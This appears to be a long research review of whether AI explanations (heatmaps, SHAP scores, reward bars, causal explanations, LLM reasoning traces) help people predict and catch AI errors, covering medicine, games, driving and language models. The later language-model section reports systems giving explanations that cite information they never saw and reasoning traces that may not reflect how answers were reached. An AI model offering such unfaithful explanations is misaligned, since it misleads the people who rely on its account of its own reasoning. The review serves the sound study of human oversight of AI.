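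The experts also applied what they had learned to a market where they had no reason to think it held. At the end, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. Experts who had seen explanations gave an average of €6,092 per square metre in districts with many Green voters and €3,140 in districts with few, a gap of almost €3,000. Without any help, the gap was about €500. Even in Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP scores had implied a gap of only about €1,265. Because each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment, the averages come from small groups and the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The experts' estimates were also not significantly further from the true prices. But the result fits the worry that people turn an explanation of a few cases into a general rule.

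These experiments measured beliefs about borrowers and apartments, not about the AI, so they are only indirect evidence about users' mental models of the system. They do suggest that a user who judges an output by whether its explanation sounds right will catch the system's mistakes only where her own beliefs are correct. If she shares the system's mistaken belief, a clear explanation will make her more certain of it.

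### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. Most of that benefit came from the advice, because adding explanations to it improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). On a task where people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is 0.9 points.

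Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the fact. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The gain did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations, and -0.02 for counterfactuals.

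*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached much the same result from less evidence. Across nine articles, it estimated that explanations added 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. It also calculated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a good deal in one setting and do real harm in another, even though the average is near zero. The two analyses defined explanations slightly differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the system's confidence as an explanation, while Haag's comparison group included some systems that showed their confidence.

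These averages measure the accuracy of people's decisions, not their understanding of the system. Haag left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, because their results are not comparable with decision accuracy. Decisions can improve even when people get no better at spotting errors. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a user deciding alone is right 60% of the time, whether or not the system is right. If she follows the system in 70 of 100 cases, chosen at random, and decides the rest herself, she gets 74 right (56 + 18). If a persuasive explanation makes her follow it in 90 cases, still chosen at random, she gets 78 right (72 + 6), but she also follows about 18 of the system's 20 wrong outputs instead of about 14.

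A user may also learn exactly where a system fails and gain nothing because she can't do better there herself. So explanations could improve some mental models even if the average gain is near zero. But if explanations regularly taught people where systems fail, and people could act on that knowledge, the average gain should be larger.

### Do users need feedback and more time?

One reply is that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that researchers have typically treated decision-makers as static recipients of AI advice, even though their mental models change. People might need to see several outputs, with their explanations and the correct answers, before explanations become useful. They could then notice, for instance, that the system tends to be wrong when its explanation rests on a single word.

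Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which had found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the typical study, participants completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants the right answers during the main task. Another review that Berger and colleagues cite found such feedback in only six of 124 studies.

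When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 better, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). The difference between the two situations was about 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations.

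This pattern fits the idea that people need feedback to make use of explanations. But none of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so the studies with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that teams did well when people were better at the task than the AI, and the new analysis did not adjust for this. The evidence on explanations with feedback also comes from only five publications, one of which supplied more than half of the results that Berger and colleagues list for the five. Only three of the ten studies reported how people's use of the AI changed over time.

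Some of the experiments above also suggest that feedback is not always enough. Marvin's workers received feedback after every round but still made little progress when errors occurred on both sides of the boundary. Nourani and colleagues' students could check the tool's results by watching the videos, but they predicted its outputs barely better than chance. By contrast, Bauer and colleagues gave their investors no feedback, so the investors could not discover that distrusting competitive borrowers was costing them money. With feedback, some might have corrected the habit.

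Many jobs resemble that game. A loan officer may wait years to learn that an approved applicant has defaulted, and she will almost never learn that a refused applicant would have repaid. She can slowly learn where the bank's model is too generous, but she has hardly any way to learn where it is too strict.

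## Evidence from medicine

If explanations can teach anyone when an AI system fails, doctors seem good candidates, because they have the training to question its output and often learn whether a diagnosis was right, for instance from a biopsy. But clinical researchers seldom ask doctors to predict what a system will do.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations of systems that read medical images. Forty-one studies measured whether clinicians could make sense of the explanations, mostly by their own rating. Thirty-six measured trust or confidence, and 36 measured decisions, usually diagnostic accuracy. None of the review's six types of outcome covers whether clinicians could predict the system's output for the next scan. The closest is safety,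 which includes whether clinicians accept outputs that the researchers know to be wrong. Only six studies tested safety explicitly. Most clinical evidence is therefore about diagnoses and attitudes, and is only indirect evidence about mental models.

### What a heatmap shows and leaves out

Explanations in medical imaging are usually heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the regions of a scan that most influenced the output. One way to make a heatmap is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colour the pixels with the largest effect. The result tends to be speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad averages the results of this calculation over several copies of the scan, each with random noise added.

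A heatmap is a feature attribution that shows which regions of an image influenced the system's output, but not which properties of those regions mattered. If the colour covers the rim of a brain tumour, the system may have responded to the rim's brightness, its thickness, its ragged shape or a flaw in the image. The heatmap could look the same in all four cases. A doctor who tries to work out which it was will probably assume that the system used the feature she would have used herself, and will then expect it to use that feature on other scans.

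### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade brain tumours from the MRI scans of 25 patients. They classified each tumour as either a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They first judged the scan alone, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad because it described the AI's workings most truthfully.

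The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%.

| Surgeons' errors | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the heatmap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

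(The averages count every surgeon equally, including six who stopped early, so they differ slightly from these totals.)

The AI's answer prevented 36 errors and caused eight, because surgeons who changed their minds at that step always switched to it. The heatmap should have helped with the second row, where surgeons needed a reason to doubt the AI. It led to three corrections there and two new mistakes.

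Interviews and comments suggest why. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted patch was central necrosis, the dead tissue in the core of some tumours, but saw that the heatmap had not highlighted a larger area of necrosis elsewhere in the same scan. The surgeon was guessing the system's rule and checking it, as a user with a good mental model has to do. The heatmap allowed the surgeon to rule out the first guess but did not suggest a better one.

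The design may have understated the heatmap's value. Surgeons always saw the heatmap last, after committing to an answer twice, and people are often reluctant to change an answer. The AI also got only three of the 25 scans wrong, which gave surgeons very few examples from which to learn when it errs.

Before showing each heatmap, Jin and colleagues also asked the surgeon whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three of the 35 surgeons wanted one for fewer than 30% of the scans, and surgeons were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. In practice, they would therefore be likely to skip the explanation when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

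### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

A heatmap is more likely to expose an error if it highlights an obviously wrong part of the image. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. As The Hospitalist reports, they first judged two patients without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

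One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps. It highlights the bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs.

| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
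| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points clinicians lost with the biased model, but this gain was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model and heatmaps than with no AI.

Most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies noticed a misplaced cue, but they saw it in ten photos and were asked what the classifier was using. The clinicians saw three patients with biased predictions and had to make a diagnosis. To spot the flaw, they needed to know that the colours showed what had driven the prediction, notice that they were in the wrong place, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Clinicians who missed any of these steps still saw a confident prediction. The experiment with clinicians is strong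 evidence that heatmaps don't at first protect busy generalists from a biased model, though clinicians who saw 50 such heatmaps might do better.

### Gestational age: the same explanation, different responses

Explanations that use examples can show more than a location in the image. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a model that estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images. The explanation shows the matching parts side by side, so a clinician can see, for example, that a region of the skull resembles the same region in a fetus of known age.

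Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated age from 65 images in each of three rounds held at least a day apart. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimate, and 14.3 days with both its estimate and an explanation. The improvement from adding the estimate was significant, but the further improvement from adding the explanation was not. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

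The average gain in the last round was small, but individual results differed widely. Six people improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than four days. A simpler reading is that the explanations may have done nothing and people just varied from one round to the next, since chance alone would often produce a six-to-four split. A group that repeated the second round without explanations would have shown how much people vary anyway. But some of the changes are large, and they came with changes in how often people agreed with the model. One person who improved by 7.1 days had agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another, who got worse by 4.4 days, went from 97% agreement to 69%, and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

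These two people show how accuracy can change without any change in understanding. The model was much better at this task than the clinicians, so their errors tended to fall when they followed it more closely, for whatever reason, and rise when they followed it less. The person whose estimates worsened most, by 4.6 days, called it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age.

Participants' age, experience and earlier opinion of AI did not predict whether explanations would help them, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had been helpful had usually improved (a correlation of 0.74, with only ten participants). In most of the studies above, by contrast, people's ratings were a poor guide to their performance. Participants' confidence rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model did not.

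Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not match how sonographers think. Sonographers normally work out gestational age by measuring the head and looking up the result on a growth chart, not by judging the look of the skull. None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. The task therefore fell outside their expertise, which may be why some found the explanations useful and others baffling.

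### A bare diagnosis, a ranked list or a chain of reasoning

A language model can explain in words what a heatmap does not show. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. The GPT-4 version was from early 2024, and newer models have since surpassed it.

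| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis that had a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of the five) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

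Only step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain, and radiologists who saw it also did significantly better than the other two groups that used AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right.

Their own data give reasons to doubt this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, by one case in 20 compared with the bare format. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so this one case could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. (A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness across all the cases did still favour it.)

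The last column of the table is also a problem for their account. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often as the group with hardly any explanation, when they should have done so less often if they were using the reasoning to catch errors. And when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mainly by their own knowledge. These percentages come from only a handful of cases in each format, so small differences between them mean little.

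Doctors shown the ranked list usually accepted GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong. This result is more striking because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses, so the format should have suited them. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups it advised. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would widen that gap if radiologists kept overruling it as often. It would also give them fewer chances to learn where it fails.

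### How strong is the wider evidence?

A count of positive studies will make explanations look effective whenever the AI is good if it credits them with the benefit of the AI's advice. Of the 34 studies in the 2026 review that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, a much more favourable result than that of these four experiments. But Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although they note elsewhere that the heatmap added nothing significant. Most of that rise came from the AI's answer.

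Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a study outside the review, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heatmaps, but they had already read every scan once without them, so a second look could have helped by itself. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that persuaded clinicians to follow the advice would improve their accuracy. Very few researchers check for this by showing clinicians false explanations, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did in ten cases.

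The eight stronger studies are less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a system's outputs. In a third, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they used a system with heatmaps on real chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that study cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions.

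Ud Din and colleagues think that explanations that use examples or medical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks, are more promising than heatmaps. This is plausible, since both give more information about what the system detected. But their best evidence for examples is a study of 118 people who were not medical experts, and it tested counterfactual images, which they count as examples. The two studies in which examples helped clinicians avoid following wrong advice had only 10 and 16 participants. Nicolson and colleagues also tested explanations that used examples, and found no significant benefit on average.

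### Prior knowledge, time and stakes

Medical results are more like other results than they first seem. The heatmap improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, close to Haag's average of 0.09 across many kinds of decision. Medical results differ more from those of laboratory tasks such as Baer and colleagues' curves, in which sound highlighting took many people from guessing to predicting the AI well.

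Prior knowledge probably explains much of that contrast. It didn't help with the curves, but a neurosurgeon who is right 82.5% of the time unaided has much less to gain from an explanation, and can check the AI's answer against her own reading of the scan. An experiment with lay people fits this account. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online workers classified extracts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance, especially when they had little confidence in their own judgement. People with explanations were also more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI was wrong too.

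Medical knowledge doesn't tell a clinician how the system works, however. A clinician can know that pneumonia is in the lungs without knowing that a coloured collarbone means the model is estimating age. Clinical tests also reward people for the right diagnosis, which they can often reach without thinking about the AI's rule, whereas tests with curves reward them for working out that rule.

Lack of time is less likely to account for the disappointing results, at least in the experiments. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit. Nicolson and colleagues' participants spent about 20 seconds on each image with explanations and 17 without, which was not a significant difference, so they either read the explanations quickly or did not read them closely. Time pressure in a real clinic would presumably reduce attention further. The review also cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians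 paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

The effect of high stakes is harder to judge, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers in any of the four experiments. A surgeon who is responsible for a real patient might study a heatmap more carefully. She might also follow the AI more readily, because a mistake is easier to defend if the software made it too. Unlike these experiments, real practice would also give her months of cases and, for many of them, a biopsy result to compare with the AI's answer. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learn when to rely on a system.

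## Evidence from games and driving

A game-playing agent, a self-driving car or a language-model agent takes a series of actions, and each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a system's output for one scan does not affect the next scan. A car may slow down on an empty road because its exit is half a mile ahead, so the current scene doesn't explain why it slowed. To predict such a system, users need to know its goals and how it behaves in different situations.

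Knowing a robot's goal is not enough to predict its next action reliably. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar told 33 people what a simulated robot would do, for example that it would go to the closest door but avoid door 4. People then predicted its next action in 12 situations, choosing from five options each time, and got only about six right. Some may not have paid attention, but the description also left out some of the robot's habits, such as moving forward before turning when it had to do both.

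Some agents have no general goal for an explanation to describe. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* describes an agent trained on the Atari game Amidar that seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed the enemies, which should have made the game easier. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so an explanation that it turned to avoid an enemy would have been false.

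### Three ways to explain a series of actions

One approach is to show users selected episodes of the agent's behaviour. In Qian and colleagues' tutorial, a delivery drone flies to green houses and avoids red ones. A clip of the drone leaving a red house shows users that it treats red houses differently, which they could not tell from a clip of it flying to a green one. Some methods select episodes using the agent's own estimates of how good each action is. Others simulate what a user believes and choose the episodes that would correct those beliefs most.

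Another approach explains an agent's choice by breaking its expected reward into parts. Such agents try actions, receive rewards and learn to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. In an invented example, an agent estimates that attacking a large fort will earn 120 points for damage to the enemy and lose 70 for damage to its own side, a total of 50. For a small fort, it estimates 60 points gained and 20 lost, a total of 40. The totals show that the agent prefers the large fort, but only the parts show that it accepts more damage to its own side in return for more damage to the enemy.

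Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that learns a separate estimate, Q, for each type of reward, c:

new Q_c(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q_c(s, a) + α × (R_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, R_c is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The learning rate, α, was 0.1, and γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, was 0.9. If the agent's estimate for enemy damage was 50 points, it received 20, and its estimate for the next situation and action is 40, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (20 + 0.9 × 40) = 50.6.

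A causal explanation describes what an action is meant to bring about. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. A user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The software compares the current number of depots (one) with the number at which barracks would have been the better choice (three). It answers that the agent built the depot to have more of them, with the eventual goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

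Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 online workers, who watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. People who saw causal explanations got 68% right, compared with 53% of those who saw no explanations and 56% of those told only which variables mattered. A more detailed causal explanation was not significantly better than none. The gain is large for this field, but the researchers drew the causal graph by hand and reduced the game to four actions and nine variables.

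### StarCraft II with a flawed partner

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), it aimed to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. In the final study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in StarCraft II defended a base with squads of marines. They could hand over a squad to an AI, which the researchers had designed to fail in about a third of the waves of attackers. For example, if there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and an odd number of marines, the AI's marines stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy.

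Participants first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after seeing explanations. They saw the explanations in a review after the game, where they could replay it and select any of the AI's actions. One example, from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, is that the AI would have moved to a different location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half of the screen. The software generated these explanations from a separate causal model, which correctly predicted over 99% of the AI's actions in games it had not been trained on.

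Many participants began with badly wrong mental models. Some saw a few failures, decided the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others described it as if it were a person scared of big enemies, or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was just attacking whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. They were used to commercial games, whose developers make sure the AI nearly always behaves as players expect.

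After the explanations, participants had more accurate mental models and scored higher. They used the AI more where it did well and less where it did badly, and some drew enemies out of the bottom left quarter to keep the AI from failing. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

However, they compared phases of play and describe no separate group that kept playing without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a study without explanations, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues found that people who played ten rounds of a word-guessing game with an AI understood it no better than people who played five. That makes practice a less likely cause, although five extra rounds gave people little practice.

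An experimenter also led a tutorial on each explanation, and participants read explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning before exploring on their own. They also saw stark contrasts between good and bad behaviour. As with Kulesza and colleagues' radio tutorial, some of the improvement may therefore be due to the teaching and not the interface. *CAMEL*, a page by Charles River Analytics, the company that led the project, reports that the study supported all its major hypotheses but gives no figures. Another game study, Druce, Harradon and Tittle's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that explanations increased users' trust and acceptance, though not necessarily their understanding.

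### Reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They built a simple game in which an agent controls a tank and attacks one of up to four objects on a map. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, predicted each of 14 attacks and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw bars for each part of the expected reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

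At the end, participants described how the agent worked. They earned full marks for saying that it acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies instead of friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. The gap was about 23 points out of 100, by a rough calculation from the published statistics.

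When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker and not significant (p = 0.086). The study therefore does not prove that people need both. The bars also revealed that the agent predicted heavy damage to its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Random actions during training had sometimes made it attack its own side, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. But people with reward bars also found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps.

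The results for predictions depended on the situation:

| Situation | Who predicted the agent's choice best |
|---|---|
| There was an enemy tank on the map (three attacks) | The two groups with reward bars |
| The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies (two attacks) | The group with both explanations, but no better than guessing |
| Three other attacks | The group with no explanations; the group with both did worst |

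The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, probably because its six types of reward covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks. People who had not seen the bars often expected it to defend a friendly city from a nearby tank, as they would have done themselves.

At the points in the last row of the table, the extra information seems to have made prediction harder. The screen could show 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps, and some people tried to take everything into account. At one of these points, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. No group became noticeably better at predicting over the 14 attacks. Explanations therefore helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict its actions, much as in Hamid and colleagues' tic-tac-toe experiment.

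### Predicting a car on a highway

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested whether the form of an explanation matters when the content stays the same. In an online study, 231 people watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway and took a forward simulation test, predicting the car's next actions in four short clips. They then answered the same questions again with a description of the car's whole decision rule, presented as a decision tree, plain text, simplified text with a better layout, or a program of if-else statements.

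People who had the tree predicted the car's behavior best. They answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the plain text. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Trust did not differ significantly among the four forms.

Participants could look at the rule while they answered, so the test mainly shows which form is easiest to apply. A passenger trying to anticipate a car's next move probably won't have the tree in front of her, and people in *Rules or Weights?* did much worse once it was hidden. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can only compare the four forms with one another.

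Users' backgrounds may matter too. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that the simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, but it is unclear from their statistics whether it beat the tree for these people or only trailed it by less. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so the finding needs a larger test before designers choose formats based on it.

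### Summaries tailored to what the user believes

Qian and colleagues adapt the content of the explanation to the user's current mental model. Their software, PPS, starts with a list of rules a robot might be following. It asks the user to predict the robot's actions, uses her answers to estimate which rules she thinks the robot follows, and shows her the episodes that should most increase her belief in the right one.

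Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the drone seeks green houses, red houses, both or neither. If she sees a clip of it flying to a green house and understands it, she can rule out "red" and "neither", and her belief in "green" rises from 25% to 50%. PPS initially sets her chance of understanding a clip at 50%, so it estimates her new belief as 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%. A clip of the drone leaving a red house would then help her rule out "both". A user deciding between "green" and "neither" would learn more from seeing the drone fly to a green house.

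In the main experiment, 30 students learned how two robots behaved after a supposed software update. Half saw tailored episodes and half saw the same number of standard ones. When asked to identify and rank the robot's goals, the tailored group scored significantly higher than the other group on both a navigation task (86% vs. 71%) and a rescue task (88% vs. 77%). The tailored group also did better on questions about single actions, but the researchers do not report that difference as significant.

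It is less clear that the tailoring worked as intended. When Qian and colleagues gave 33 people a known belief to start with, PPS identified it exactly for 12 of them in the rescue task and only two in the navigation task, although it often picked a very similar rule. Random guessing among the 32 candidate navigation rules would get about one of the 33 right. The tailored episodes may have been better for other reasons, such as covering more informative situations. Giving some students the episodes tailored to somebody else would help test this.

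### Why the results look better than for single predictions

One reason is that an agent's goals carry over from one situation to another. A player who learns that an agent gets no reward for attacking tanks can use that knowledge on every map that has a tank, whereas the words that matter in one film review may not appear in the next. Several of these explanations also described the agent's goals or its whole rule, so users had less to work out. Players also see within seconds what the agent does next, and in the DARPA study, their scores depended on understanding the agent.

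The simplicity of the games probably explains much of the rest. Anderson and colleagues' agent had at most four targets, while the full version of StarCraft II offers an estimated 10²⁶ possible actions. The most direct evidence comes from the DARPA team, whose first attempt with StarCraft II had limited success because the scenario needed such a sophisticated AI that an hour of explanations could not cover its behaviour. The team later planted failures that could each be stated in a sentence, unlike those of an agent that has merely memorised its moves.

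But explanations can fail even in a simple setting, as Baer and colleagues found with their curves. Goals that carry over, quick feedback and good teaching may also matter. Researchers could test this by giving the same kind of explanation for agents of increasing complexity, with a group at each level that gets no explanation.

So far, these results are a weak guide to real cars. Madumal and colleagues' causal models predicted an agent's actions with 91% to 95% accuracy in a simplified StarCraft II, but only about 57% for a simulated walking robot, because the method did not handle continuous movement well. Steering and braking are also continuous, so a causal explanation of why a real car braked could easily be wrong.

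## Evidence from language models

A language model can explain its own answers in fluent prose, whereas explaining a classifier takes separate software such as LIME. Anyone can read the language model's explanation, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. LIME and SHAP can also be wrong, but they are at least based on tests of how a model's output changes when its input changes.

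### Four kinds of written explanation

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer. The model produces each word partly from the words before it, so the trace can affect the answer. But the trace can leave out factors that affected the answer or include steps that did not. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers through traces that had no meaningful content.

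Many users never see the trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. A summary is quicker to read, but it can add errors or make a confused trace look orderly.

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after it has answered, so it cannot have used the explanation to reach the answer. The explanation may still be accurate, but the procedure does not ensure that.

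The fourth kind of explanation is prose that a language model writes from SHAP scores, a type of feature attribution. Its soundness depends on how sound the scores are and whether the language model restates them correctly.

### Explanations from systems that could not see colour

Before reasoning traces became common, Sieker, Junker and colleagues tested written explanations in *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), using three systems that answered questions about pictures and explained their answers. For some questions, the researchers secretly gave the systems a black-and-white picture, while all 160 participants saw it in colour. They used only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in black and white, so they could attribute each wrong answer to the missing colour.

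Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. After each answer, participants rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for black-and-white pictures across the four combinations of system and picture set.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
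| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colour, an ability the researchers had removed. One reason is that the systems kept mentioning colours they could not see. When asked the season in a black-and-white photo, one system answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had presumably guessed that the trees were green because trees usually are.

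Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence. This is right for colour, but the higher ratings for shapes and materials may be more accurate than the lower ones, since the researchers had not removed those abilities. The gap between the ratings for colour and those for the other three abilities widened slightly with explanations, from 0.26 to 0.37. The explanations may therefore have helped people a little to identify the fault while making it seem less serious.

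Each participant rated a mixture of systems, with and without colour, and so never had one stable system to learn about. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what people infer from a single answer than of the mental model they would build over weeks of use.

### Do traces expose wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested the first three kinds of explanation on high school graduates, who could follow a technical argument but probably not solve the problems themselves. The participants, in five groups of 25, saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

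| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Answer and post-hoc argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and post-hoc arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

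The paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for traces do not support this. People accepted wrong answers just as often with a trace as without one, and accepted right answers about 15 points more often, so the traces helped if that difference is real. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, though by only four points for wrong ones.

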